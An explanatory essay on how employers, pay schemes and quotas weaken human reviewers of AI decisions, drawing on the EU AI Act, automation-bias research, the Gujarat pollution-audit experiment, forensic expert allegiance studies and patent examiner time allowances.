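# When the human reviewer of an AI system works for the party that profits from approval

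## How an employer, a pay scheme or a quota can weaken a human check

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that at least one person supervises an AI system and usually has the authority to influence what it does or reverse its effects. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses roughly this definition and notes that demands for such oversight have become prominent in ethical guidelines and legislation. The hope is that the person will spot an inaccurate or discriminatory output, or judge an unusual case better than a machine would. Whether they do depends partly on their skill and the software, and also on who employs them, how they are paid and how many other cases are waiting.

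In a hypothetical case, a loan officer at a mortgage lender has 45 files to review in a day, with ten minutes scheduled for each. In the thirty-first, an AI system recommends granting the loan, but the applicant's stated income looks high for the job. Calling the applicant's employer would settle the matter but take fifteen minutes. The lender earns a fee on every loan and sells the debt to investors within the month. The officer clicks "confirm" without calling, and the file now shows that a human reviewed the decision.

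The loan officer is a reviewer, a person whose task is to check a decision, an output or a system, and who can in principle stop or change it. She gave her approval, which here means she let the thing under review stand. A reviewer has structural independence when the party under review does not select, pay, schedule, dismiss or silence them. The loan officer lacks it because her lender can do all of these things.

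Approval in this sense may not benefit the customer. The mortgage lender profits when a "yes" stands. A health insurer whose AI recommends refusing a claim may profit when the insurer's own doctor confirms the refusal, and an AI developer profits when the staff who test a new model let the release go ahead. But employers don't gain from every approval. A lender that keeps its loans on its own books loses money on the bad ones, so it has a reason to want that phone call made. The conflict is strongest when the employer profits from approvals and other people are harmed by the errors.

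### Four steps between an error and its correction

For a reviewer to prevent harm, four things have to happen in order. The reviewer has to examine the case, notice the error, and report it, and then somebody has to act on the report. The catch rate is the share of real errors that get through all four steps:

catch rate = examined × noticed × reported × acted on

Each factor is a share of the errors left after the previous step, so "reported" is the share of noticed errors that the reviewer reports. The numbers below are invented, only to show how the multiplication works for 1,000 real errors.

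| Invented situation | Examined | Noticed | Reported | Acted on | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special pressure | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | about 539 |
| A quota halves noticing | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 | about 269 |
| Fear of the employer cuts reporting | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 | about 299 |
| Quota and fear together | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.90 | about 150 |

Even the comfortable case loses 461 errors, although none of its four numbers looks scandalous. With both pressures at work the check misses 850.

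Strength at one step also cannot make up for a large weakness at another. Suppose the employer in the third row trains its frightened reviewers so well that they notice every error they examine. They would catch about 428 errors, still fewer than the ordinary reviewers in the first row, because half of the errors they notice would still get through.

In practice, the steps affect one another. A reviewer who learns that nobody acts on reports will write fewer of them and may eventually stop looking. The catch rate also ignores false alarms, so a useless reviewer who flags every case would still count as examining, noticing and reporting everything.

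An employer can weaken a human check at several steps. A throughput quota, meaning a required number of cases per hour or a fixed time allowance per case, mostly makes reviewers less likely to notice problems, and it also reduces how many cases they examine if they start skipping files. Pay that depends on the verdict mostly discourages reporting, though it probably affects noticing as well, since a person who earns more by finding nothing has little reason to look closely. The power to dismiss reviewers also discourages reporting. At the last step, a manager who controls the final decision or publication can accept a report and then ignore it. Hiring comes before all of these steps, and an employer that selects people who rarely object will seldom need to threaten them.

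In the file, all of this looks the same. A click that follows careful reading, a click after forty seconds and a click by someone worried about the rent all leave the same entry. To tell them apart, one has to ask about the arrangement around the reviewer:

- Who selects the reviewer?
- Who pays, and does the amount change with the verdict or with the number of cases closed?
- Who sets the workload?
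- Who can dismiss the reviewer, or decline to renew the contract?
- Who controls publication of what the reviewer finds?
- Who checks the reviewer? The usual tool is a back-check, in which someone else reviews a random sample of the same cases again and so measures the accuracy of the original review.

For the loan officer, the answer to the first five questions is the lender. The answer to the last is nobody.

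### Automation bias

Much of the research on human oversight concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. This can happen without any conflict of interest. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the bias was well documented in aviation long before large language models, and that psychologists treat it mainly as a problem of attention. Tiredness, poor training, confusing interfaces, complex tasks and heavy workloads all contribute to it.

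AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, have made the problem more visible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which a user who is repeatedly asked for permission to continue stops paying close attention to what the requests are for. The paper connects this to an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is to intervene when needed.

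In the four-step account, automation bias mostly weakens the noticing step. The reviewer wants to catch errors but fails to see them, so better training or a better screen might help. A reviewer with a stake in approval can see the error and still approve. Workload connects the two problems, because tired and hurried people rely more on the machine, and the employer decides how hurried they are. An employer that profits from approval can therefore get more of it by raising the pace of work, without threatening or bribing anyone, and quite possibly without intending to.

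### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The Act divides this duty between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the mortgage example, the provider is a software company and the deployer is the lender.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which incorporates amendments up to July 2026. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias,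 which the Article mentions by name.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page states the deployer's central duty, which is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Neither Article covers who employs the reviewer, how the reviewer is paid, how many cases a day are too many, or whether the deployer may dismiss a reviewer who overrides the system too often. If anything, Article 26(3) favours the deployer's discretion, because it preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when implementing the oversight measures.

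A determined lawyer could argue from the existing wording that a reviewer whose employer punishes overrides lacks "authority", and that a reviewer given ten minutes for a twenty-five-minute job lacks "support". A provider could also write a minimum review time into the instructions for use, since Article 14 allows it to identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out and Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow the instructions. It is unclear whether such a requirement would prevail over the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The provider may also be reluctant to include one, because its customer probably bought the system to save time.

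Article 14 requires a second reviewer in one area, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate. If two reviewers in the earlier invented example each notice 70% of errors, independently of one another, together they notice 91%, and the number caught rises from 539 to about 700. But if one manager can dismiss them both, and fear holds the chance of a report at 0.5 whether one or both of them noticed the error, the pair catches about 389. Article 14 does not require the two people to work for different employers.

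Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the explicit duty concerning automation bias falls on providers, while deployers control several of its causes, including workload. They think Article 26 can plausibly be read as requiring deployers to make reviewers aware of the bias, so far as deployers control its causes, though the Article does not mention the bias. They treat it as a separate question whether deployers must also make the bias less likely, for instance by lightening the workload. They also see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet their own duty just by printing a warning. Enforcement would be hard because a single bad decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias. The most practical evidence they suggest is expert testimony, for instance from a psychologist who looks at the time stamps on a reviewer's decisions.

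Neither Article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education and asylum, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, as updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

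### Accounts that include motive

Academic work on oversight covers the reviewer's motives more than the legislation does. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer lacks it if the stop button does not work or if the workplace ignores their objections by default. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what an intervention would do. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk.

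They summarize the theory as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions", because they hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. The competence and training that Article 26 calls for provide epistemic access, and the authority it calls for provides causal power. A deployer that gives all three to a reviewer with normal self-control therefore has someone to blame when things go wrong, but it does not yet have an effective check, because the reviewer must also have fitting intentions.

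A reviewer's intentions are also hard to correct from the outside. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study of how to build interfaces for reviewers, adopts the same four conditions but acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, several of them at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treat oversight as a security problem in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025). They list coercion and bribery among the ways to attack an oversight arrangement, and note that poor working conditions can reduce a reviewer's motivation even without an attacker. Few people would call a bonus for closed files a bribe, but it creates a similar incentive.

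Ben Green, who analysed 41 policy documents on human oversight from around the world, doubts human oversight as a policy. As Sterz and colleagues summarise the criticism, there is little evidence that people can reliably combine their judgment with a system's to reach better decisions than either would alone, and a human in the process may simply lend legitimacy to a flawed system. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it. Sterz and colleagues consider the record mixed, and cite cases in which operators did catch a machine's errors. Green's demand is still reasonable, but the value of the evidence depends heavily on how the institution runs the test. Testing laboratory volunteers, who have no quota and no boss, would show how much people notice but almost nothing about how much employees report.

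The opposite of relying on the reviewer's good character is what political theorists call institutionalised distrust. Democracies limit terms of office, divide powers and let courts overrule officials because any official might be incompetent or self-interested, and citizens can trust the system more as a result. Applied to AI, this would mean having groups make decisions, giving people a right of appeal, and rotating auditors so that none of them needs to please a client to win the next contract. But an auditor who rotates out after two years takes away what they learned about the system, and group members who share an employer may also share its interests.

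Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but cannot in practice judge independently, because they lack time, evidence, authority or incentives. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common this is, but it proposes measures that fit the four steps quite well. Average review time per case is a rough sign of whether reviewers examine cases. Planting errors on purpose shows how many they detect. Escalation rates help measure reporting, and checking later whether reviewers were able to change outcomes helps measure the last step.

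Testing reviewers with planted errors has a weakness when their employer profits from approval. A reviewer risks nothing by flagging a planted error, since no real loan or product launch depends on it, and anyone who suspects a test has every reason to be diligent. A reviewer could therefore score highly on planted errors and still stay silent about real ones. Isolating the employer's influence would require similar reviewers to check similar cases for different employers, and then someone independent of those employers to recheck the cases.

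## Pollution auditors and court experts: two experiments on who hires the reviewer

Two experiments come close to that comparison. In one, on pollution auditors in India, a second team could visit the same plant a few days later and measure the same chimney. In the other, American forensic psychologists and psychiatrists scored identical case files for what they believed were opposing sides. Neither experiment involved machine recommendations, so automation bias cannot explain the results.

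### The audit market in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's emissions, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original scheme, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

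The court had foreseen some of these problems. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

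The researchers and the regulator designed a different system and tried it for two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under the new system, and the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
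- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool. At 45,000 rupees, it covered the cost of measuring and left a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The researchers calculated how far each auditor's readings lay from the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

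Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the control plants, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution under both systems.

### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors greatly underreported pollution. Auditors at control plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gases, while back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a plant looks compliant without attracting attention. Only 19% of back-check readings fell in that range. If plants had actually been keeping their emissions just under the limit, the back-check readings would have clustered there too.

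Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings at control plants met the standard. The auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher, so 29% of their reported readings falsely showed compliance. Under the new system, that share fell by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors at treatment plants still put 39% of particulate readings in the suspicious band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

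These figures suggest that roughly one violation in three reached the regulator at control plants, where about 44% of readings broke the standard and auditors reported about 16% of readings as violations. At treatment plants, the figures were about 38% and 33%, so roughly six violations in seven reached the regulator. This estimate assumes that nearly all the errors favoured the plant. It combines the first three steps of the catch rate (examining, noticing and reporting) and covers only plants that filed an audit. Around three in ten plants filed none in a given year, and the new system did not clearly change that.

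### The same firms under two systems

The new system paid better and auditors volunteered for it, so it could have attracted more honest auditors. To address this possibility, Duflo and colleagues used the audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time (9 of the 42 firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second). They included an auditor fixed effect, a statistical adjustment that gives every firm its own baseline. The analysis therefore compares a firm's reports at treatment plants with the same firm's reports at control plants, and a firm that is equally strict or lenient everywhere contributes nothing to the result.

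In this comparison, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the new system. Without the adjustment, the difference was 15 points. The reports therefore did not improve because better firms wrote them. Extra money alone doesn't explain the improvement either, since a richer firm could also have afforded careful work at its control plants.

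This result has two caveats. When Duflo and colleagues measured reported pollution against matching back-checks, which existed for far fewer readings, the within-firm difference was no smaller, but the estimate was much less precise and not statistically significant (p = 0.12). An audit firm may also employ several teams, so "the same auditor" means the same firm, not necessarily the same person taking the samples. A manager could have sent the careful staff to the plants where a back-check was likely, which would still be a response to the incentives, but a different one from the same people reporting more honestly.

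### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants than at control plants. (A standard deviation measures how far readings typically are from their average.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the gap, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11. But Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings are genuine, including the plants' long records of violations.

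The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants cleaned up, but plants slightly over the limit mostly carried on as before. This is probably because an accurate report changed a plant's behaviour when the plant had reason to expect the regulator to act on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they found less than one and a half times the limit.

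### Which of the four parts worked

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual changes, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would work alone. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Back-checks would do little while auditors needed a reputation for leniency to win the next contract. Random assignment would not help much if the fee did not cover the measurements. The Gujarat experiment therefore does not prove that random assignment alone cuts false reports by 80%.

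There is some non-experimental evidence on accuracy pay. Reported pollution at treatment plants fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when accuracy pay began. Control plants showed no such jump. The researchers attribute the jump to auditors becoming more truthful, which seems right. But they had also just shown auditors how the pay formula would have scored their first-year readings, and learning those scores may account for part of the jump. The researchers offer more tentative evidence that back-checks mattered too. At control plants, audit firms reported more accurately after a recent back-check on one of their clients.

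Duflo and colleagues put the package's gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300, though they call these numbers "far from definitive".

### Later reforms in India and Italy

Gujarat's regulator changed its rules on 23 January 2015. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, the new guidelines require random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work. 3ie's account of the reform doesn't mention accuracy pay or the central pool, which some proposals for auditing AI companies also include.

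A decade later, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) introduced a national scheme through the Environment Audit Rules. Rule 13 requires auditors to be assigned at random, and rule 12 bars those with family or financial ties to the company. Rule 14 leaves the audit fee and how it is paid to central government guidelines. Rule 3 also lists audits that an auditor undertakes "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project. This seems hard to reconcile with rule 13, and much will depend on the guidelines.

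Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address conflicts of interest created by how auditors are paid. It also describes a bottleneck in enforcement. A former chairman of one state pollution board told the outlet that the authorities would still have to act on whatever the auditors found, but 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state boards were vacant in early 2025.

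A later test in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of how auditors are appointed. Until 2011, Italian mayors could choose the auditors of their municipal budgets. A reform that year replaced their choice with random assignment, but each municipality switched only when its current auditor's term ran out. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, the reform's other provisions took effect everywhere at once, so researchers could compare towns that had switched with towns that were still waiting.

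Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that randomly assigning auditors to towns led to larger budget surpluses and higher debt repayments, mainly because the towns became better at raising taxes. The effects were larger where auditors had previously been most at risk of capture. They were also larger where the auditors had more expertise, which suggests that ending the auditor's tie to the mayor works best when the new auditor is skilled. The study measured the state of the budget rather than the accuracy of the audit, so it supports the Gujarat result but does not replicate it.

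### Experts who believed they were neutral

An auditor who reports a reading without taking one knows it. Most reviewers would never do that, and may reasonably feel that the Gujarat results don't apply to them. The research on court experts is about people who, like these reviewers, would not knowingly make up a result.

In the United States, about 20 states allow courts to confine some sex offenders in mental hospitals after their prison sentences end. Each side may bring an expert to assess how dangerous the person is. In an early study of real cases, opposing experts who scored the same offenders on the same psychopathy test agreed poorly. Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training* reports that their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and that the differences favoured the side that had hired the expert.

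The allegiance effect is the tendency of experts to reach conclusions that favour the side that hired them. Real cases cannot show whether being hired causes it, because lawyers may also pick experts who already agree with them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call this a selection effect. Some experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Nine percent would take capital cases from the defence but not from the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. That nine percent opposed the death penalty more strongly than colleagues who would work for anyone.

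To separate the two effects, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues ran an experiment, reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two risk assessment tools in return for some paid consulting a few weeks later. The 108 who came back were randomly assigned to the prosecution or the defence. An attorney met each of them for about fifteen minutes, said he worked for that side and gave a mild version of its outlook. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* adds that he hinted at more paid work to come. The experts earned $400 each and scored up to four offenders, all using the same real, anonymised files.

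Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap, measured as d (the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group), was 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

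The gap was wider on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), where the evaluator must judge traits such as superficial charm. The prosecution group's scores averaged about three points higher on the three main cases, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairings. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%. A six-point difference matters because a score of 30 is the usual threshold for considering someone dangerous.

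The other tool, the Static-99R, relies more on recorded facts and leaves less room for disagreement. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013), a blog account of the experiment, reports a statistically significant difference in only one of the four cases.

The abstract claims an effect only "among some forensic experts", and Murrie says that most people in the field do try to be objective. But they are less good at judging whether they succeed. Pacific Standard reports that when the researchers later sent participants their scores, the experts still believed the problem lay with others. Public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

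Like the Gujarat reform, this experiment changed several things at once. The attorney gave the experts a team, a point of view and the prospect of more money. *Adversarial allegiance* (2015), a forensic psychologist's account of Murrie and Boccaccini's review of the field, reports that the two researchers take no position on which of these matters most.

Later experiments have given mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse. The side that supposedly hired them made no significant difference to how credible they rated the allegation, though it slightly affected which evidence they stressed. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier projects that shared the same materials, only one of which found an allegiance effect. The effect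 is real in some settings, but these results don't support treating 0.85 as its usual size.

### Remedies for lying and for leaning

Most of the false readings in Gujarat look deliberate. An auditor who invents a number weighs the fee and the next contract against the chance of being caught. Back-checks, pay tied to accuracy and the threat of losing a licence change that calculation.

An expert who is biased without noticing makes no such calculation. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, a psychological study of people affiliated with an interested party, found that their judgments shifted towards that party even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, which indicates that they believed what they were reporting. Max Bazerman and colleagues had applied the same idea to accountants in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*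 (1997). They argued that even honest auditors are psychologically unable to judge impartially when the company they audit hires them, pays them and can fire them.

Some familiar remedies look weak on this view. According to James R. Martin's summary of a 2002 follow-up article, Bazerman and two co-authors argued that penalties are not the solution, that stricter accounting standards will not help much because a little ambiguity is enough for bias to enter, and that disclosing a conflict of interest could even make the auditor more biased. They wanted to remove the incentives for bias. The Gujarat reform fits this advice fairly well, since it cut the auditor's tie to the plant instead of asking the auditor to resist its influence.

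Teaching people to reason more carefully has also had disappointing results. In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, half of the participants used a structured method from intelligence analysis, in which they listed the evidence and marked whether each item fitted each of three competing explanations. The method made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they stressed.

To reduce leaning, it makes more sense to change what reviewers know or who appoints them. A court can appoint the expert, or an intermediary can send the file without naming the client. Some Australian courts make the opposing experts meet and work through their differences, a practice known as "hot tubbing". There is less evidence for these remedies than for the Gujarat package. In Otzipka and Volbert's study, the emphasis that court-hired experts placed on evidence fell between that of the experts hired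 by each side, but did not differ significantly from either.

Back-checks can also reveal bias in psychopathy scores, but they need more cases than they do for wastewater samples. A second laboratory can approach a sample's true value, whereas a second psychopathy score is only another opinion, so one disagreement is little evidence of bias. A hundred disagreements are much stronger evidence if most of the original scores favour the party that hired the scorer and the second scorer works for someone else.

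Hiding the client's identity doesn't help with a salaried reviewer such as the loan officer, because she knows whose files she is checking. Her lender could stop tying her career prospects to approvals, but it would still employ her.

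## Patent examiners: what less time per case does to approvals

Patent examiners have some of the independence that the Gujarat reform gave to auditors. At the United States Patent and Trademark Office, applicants do not choose their examiner, and supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group that covers one technical field. Examiners draw a government salary and cannot lose a client by refusing a patent. But they must meet a production quota that gives them less time per application after each promotion. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, two American law professors, have used those promotions to measure how having less time affects reviewers whom applicants cannot hire or fire.

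### Why a refusal takes longer than a grant

To earn a patent, an invention must be new and not obvious to a person skilled in the field. The examiner reads the application, searches the "prior art" (earlier patents and publications) and looks for a reason to refuse. A single earlier document that covers the whole invention is enough to show that it is not new. Showing that it is obvious usually takes longer, because the examiner must combine several documents and explain why the invention would have been an obvious step from them.

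The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who cannot state a ground for refusal must grant the patent. An examiner who runs out of time therefore approves the application. Too little time can lower the catch rate by reducing both noticing and reporting. The examiner may never find the crucial document, or may find it but lack the hours to write the rejection.

Patent examiners can earn the same credit for granting a patent as for refusing it, but an immediate grant takes less work. According to Wilson-deGrazia (2019), in *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics*, examiners earn 1.25 credits for a first rejection and 0.75 for the next decision, whether that is a grant or a final rejection. An immediate grant earns all 2 credits at once. Time pressure need not favour approval in other jobs. Its effect on an insurance doctor who confirms denials in seconds,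 or on a content moderator with a quota, depends on which verdict is quicker to reach.

### Following examiners through their promotions

The time allowance depends on the technical field and the examiner's federal pay grade, which for most examiners ranges from about GS-7 to GS-14. Each promotion cuts the hours per application by roughly 10 to 15%, presumably because better examiners work faster. A GS-14 examiner gets about half as much time as a GS-7 examiner for the same application. Frakes and Wasserman tested the effect of these allowances in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014). At that time, the allowances had barely changed since 1976, apart from two extra hours for everyone in 2010.

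The data cover 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012, matched to the grades of about 9,000 examiners. Each examiner was compared with themselves at different grades, just as the Gujarat study compared the same audit firms under two systems. The table shows how many hours examiners get in two fields and how far the grant rate rises above its GS-7 level.

| Grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate (points) | Rise with full adjustment for experience (points) |
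|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14, may sign all decisions alone | 23.4 | 10.2 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Both estimates adjust for the calendar year. Because an examiner gains a year of service every year, this also accounts for any steady change in the grant rate with experience. The estimate in the last column also adjusts separately for each two-year block of experience, to account for uneven changes. Across all versions of their estimate, Frakes and Wasserman put the rise in the grant rate from GS-7 to GS-14 at between 9 and 19 percentage points, against an average grant rate of 68%.

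They calculate that if every examiner had as many hours per case as a GS-7, the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points. In 2014 they estimated that this would mean 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year. A later policy brief on their work, The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), gives about 40,000.

Between GS-7 and GS-14, obviousness fell by 4.4 percentage points as a share of all grounds for rejection, from an average of 45%. The share of earlier documents listed on a granted patent that were found by the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 points, from an average of 55%. Both changes are modest and both measures are crude, but they suggest that examiners searched less and made fewer of the most time-consuming rejections.

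A higher grant rate does not prove that examiners make more errors, since hurried examiners might also refuse fewer good applications. Frakes and Wasserman therefore checked whether owners later paid to keep their patents in force. For patents granted by GS-14 examiners, the renewal rate was about 21 points lower after four years and 42 points lower after eight. They infer that the extra patents were poor. The eight-year gap seems too large for that explanation alone. At these grant rates, the extra patents make up only about a quarter of a GS-14 examiner's grants, so they could lower the average by about 26 points at most, even if owners renewed none of them. Renewal also depends on whether an invention makes money, and a valid patent can cover one that doesn't.

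### Learning, selection and lighter supervision

Earlier research found that experienced examiners grant more patents, but it could not show whether individual examiners change or the stricter ones leave. Comparing each examiner with their own earlier record largely removes the effect of who leaves. In that comparison, the grant rate jumps at each promotion and eventually falls. By their ninth year at GS-14, examiners grant at a rate about 7 points below where they started in that grade. This pattern gives little support to the idea that examiners simply learn to recognise good applications, because such learning should raise the grant rate in the years between promotions. Pay rises within a grade do not produce jumps.

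Lighter supervision is harder to rule out. The last two promotions in the table cut the hours per case, but they also let examiners sign decisions without a senior colleague's review. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rise at earlier promotions, when formal supervision stays the same. They add that obviousness rejections fall the most, as one would expect if time were the problem. This second argument is weaker, because an examiner avoiding work would also skip the hardest part. And with the full adjustment for experience, 5.8 of the 10.8 points come at the two promotions that bring signing authority.

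Other evidence suggests that supervision matters at that stage. To earn the authority, examiners go through a programme of nearly two years. The office checks a substantial part of their work and promotes them only if their error rate is low. Two former examiners, Eric Blatt and Lian Huang, found that the share of decisions granting a patent fell from about 32.5% to 27.5% during the programme and then rebounded, according to *Further Evidence That Examiners Can Be Incentivized To Improve Patent Quality* (2018), a Patent Progress article by a lawyer for a technology industry association.

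The office's ordinary annual review had no such effect. A supervisor checks at least four of an examiner's decisions, but divides the errors by all the decisions the examiner issued that year. As Patent Progress points out, an average examiner whose four checked decisions were all wrong would have an error rate below 5.5%, which counts as "commendable".

### Drug patents and a second opinion from Europe

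Frakes and Wasserman's later work on medicines provides a better test of the time explanation. Drug companies patent a medicine's active ingredient, then often seek "secondary" patents on features such as the dosage or the way a patient takes it. Examiners can search for a chemical structure fairly quickly. Deciding whether a slow-release version of a known drug is obvious takes a wider search and more judgment, so a shortage of time should harm the review of secondary patents more.

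Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, used the European Patent Office as a rough check on American examiners' decisions. The European office applies similar legal standards but spends more on each application and has examiners work in teams. More than 86% of the American drug patents in the study had a European counterpart.

The share of an examiner's secondary patents that Europe also approved averaged 86%, and it was 9.7 percentage points lower in the year after a promotion than in the year before. For active ingredients the share fell 2.3 points, but the sample was small and the fall could be chance. European approval had not been declining before the promotion. It dropped at the promotion, stayed low for several months and then recovered.

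That recovery may mean that examiners gradually adapt to the shorter hours, or that they relax for a while after a promotion. Two further results support the first explanation. The drop was smaller when the European office had acted first, probably because the American examiner could use its search. And after the American office gave every examiner two extra hours per application in February 2010, European approval of secondary patents rose while approval of active-ingredient patents did not. Examiners got those hours without a promotion, so neither slacking after a promotion nor lighter supervision explains the change. But because the reform reached everyone at once, it is harder to rule out other events of early 2010.

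Together, the two studies provide strong evidence that less time per case causes more approvals, and reasonable evidence that many of the extra approvals are mistakes. The size of the effect is less certain, especially at the top grades, where supervision changes along with time.

### What the critics say

The most detailed objection comes from economists with access to the patent office's internal data. Wilson-deGrazia did much of his thesis work while employed there, and wrote the relevant chapter with Nicholas Pairolero and Mike Teodorescu. The three later published *Examination incentives, learning, and patent office outcomes* (deGrazia, Pairolero and Teodorescu, 2021). They argue that researchers had mistaken skill for laxity. Senior examiners more often telephone or meet the applicant before the first formal decision, agree on narrower claims and then grant the patent with an "examiner's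 amendment". In the data, such a patent appears to have gone through without resistance.

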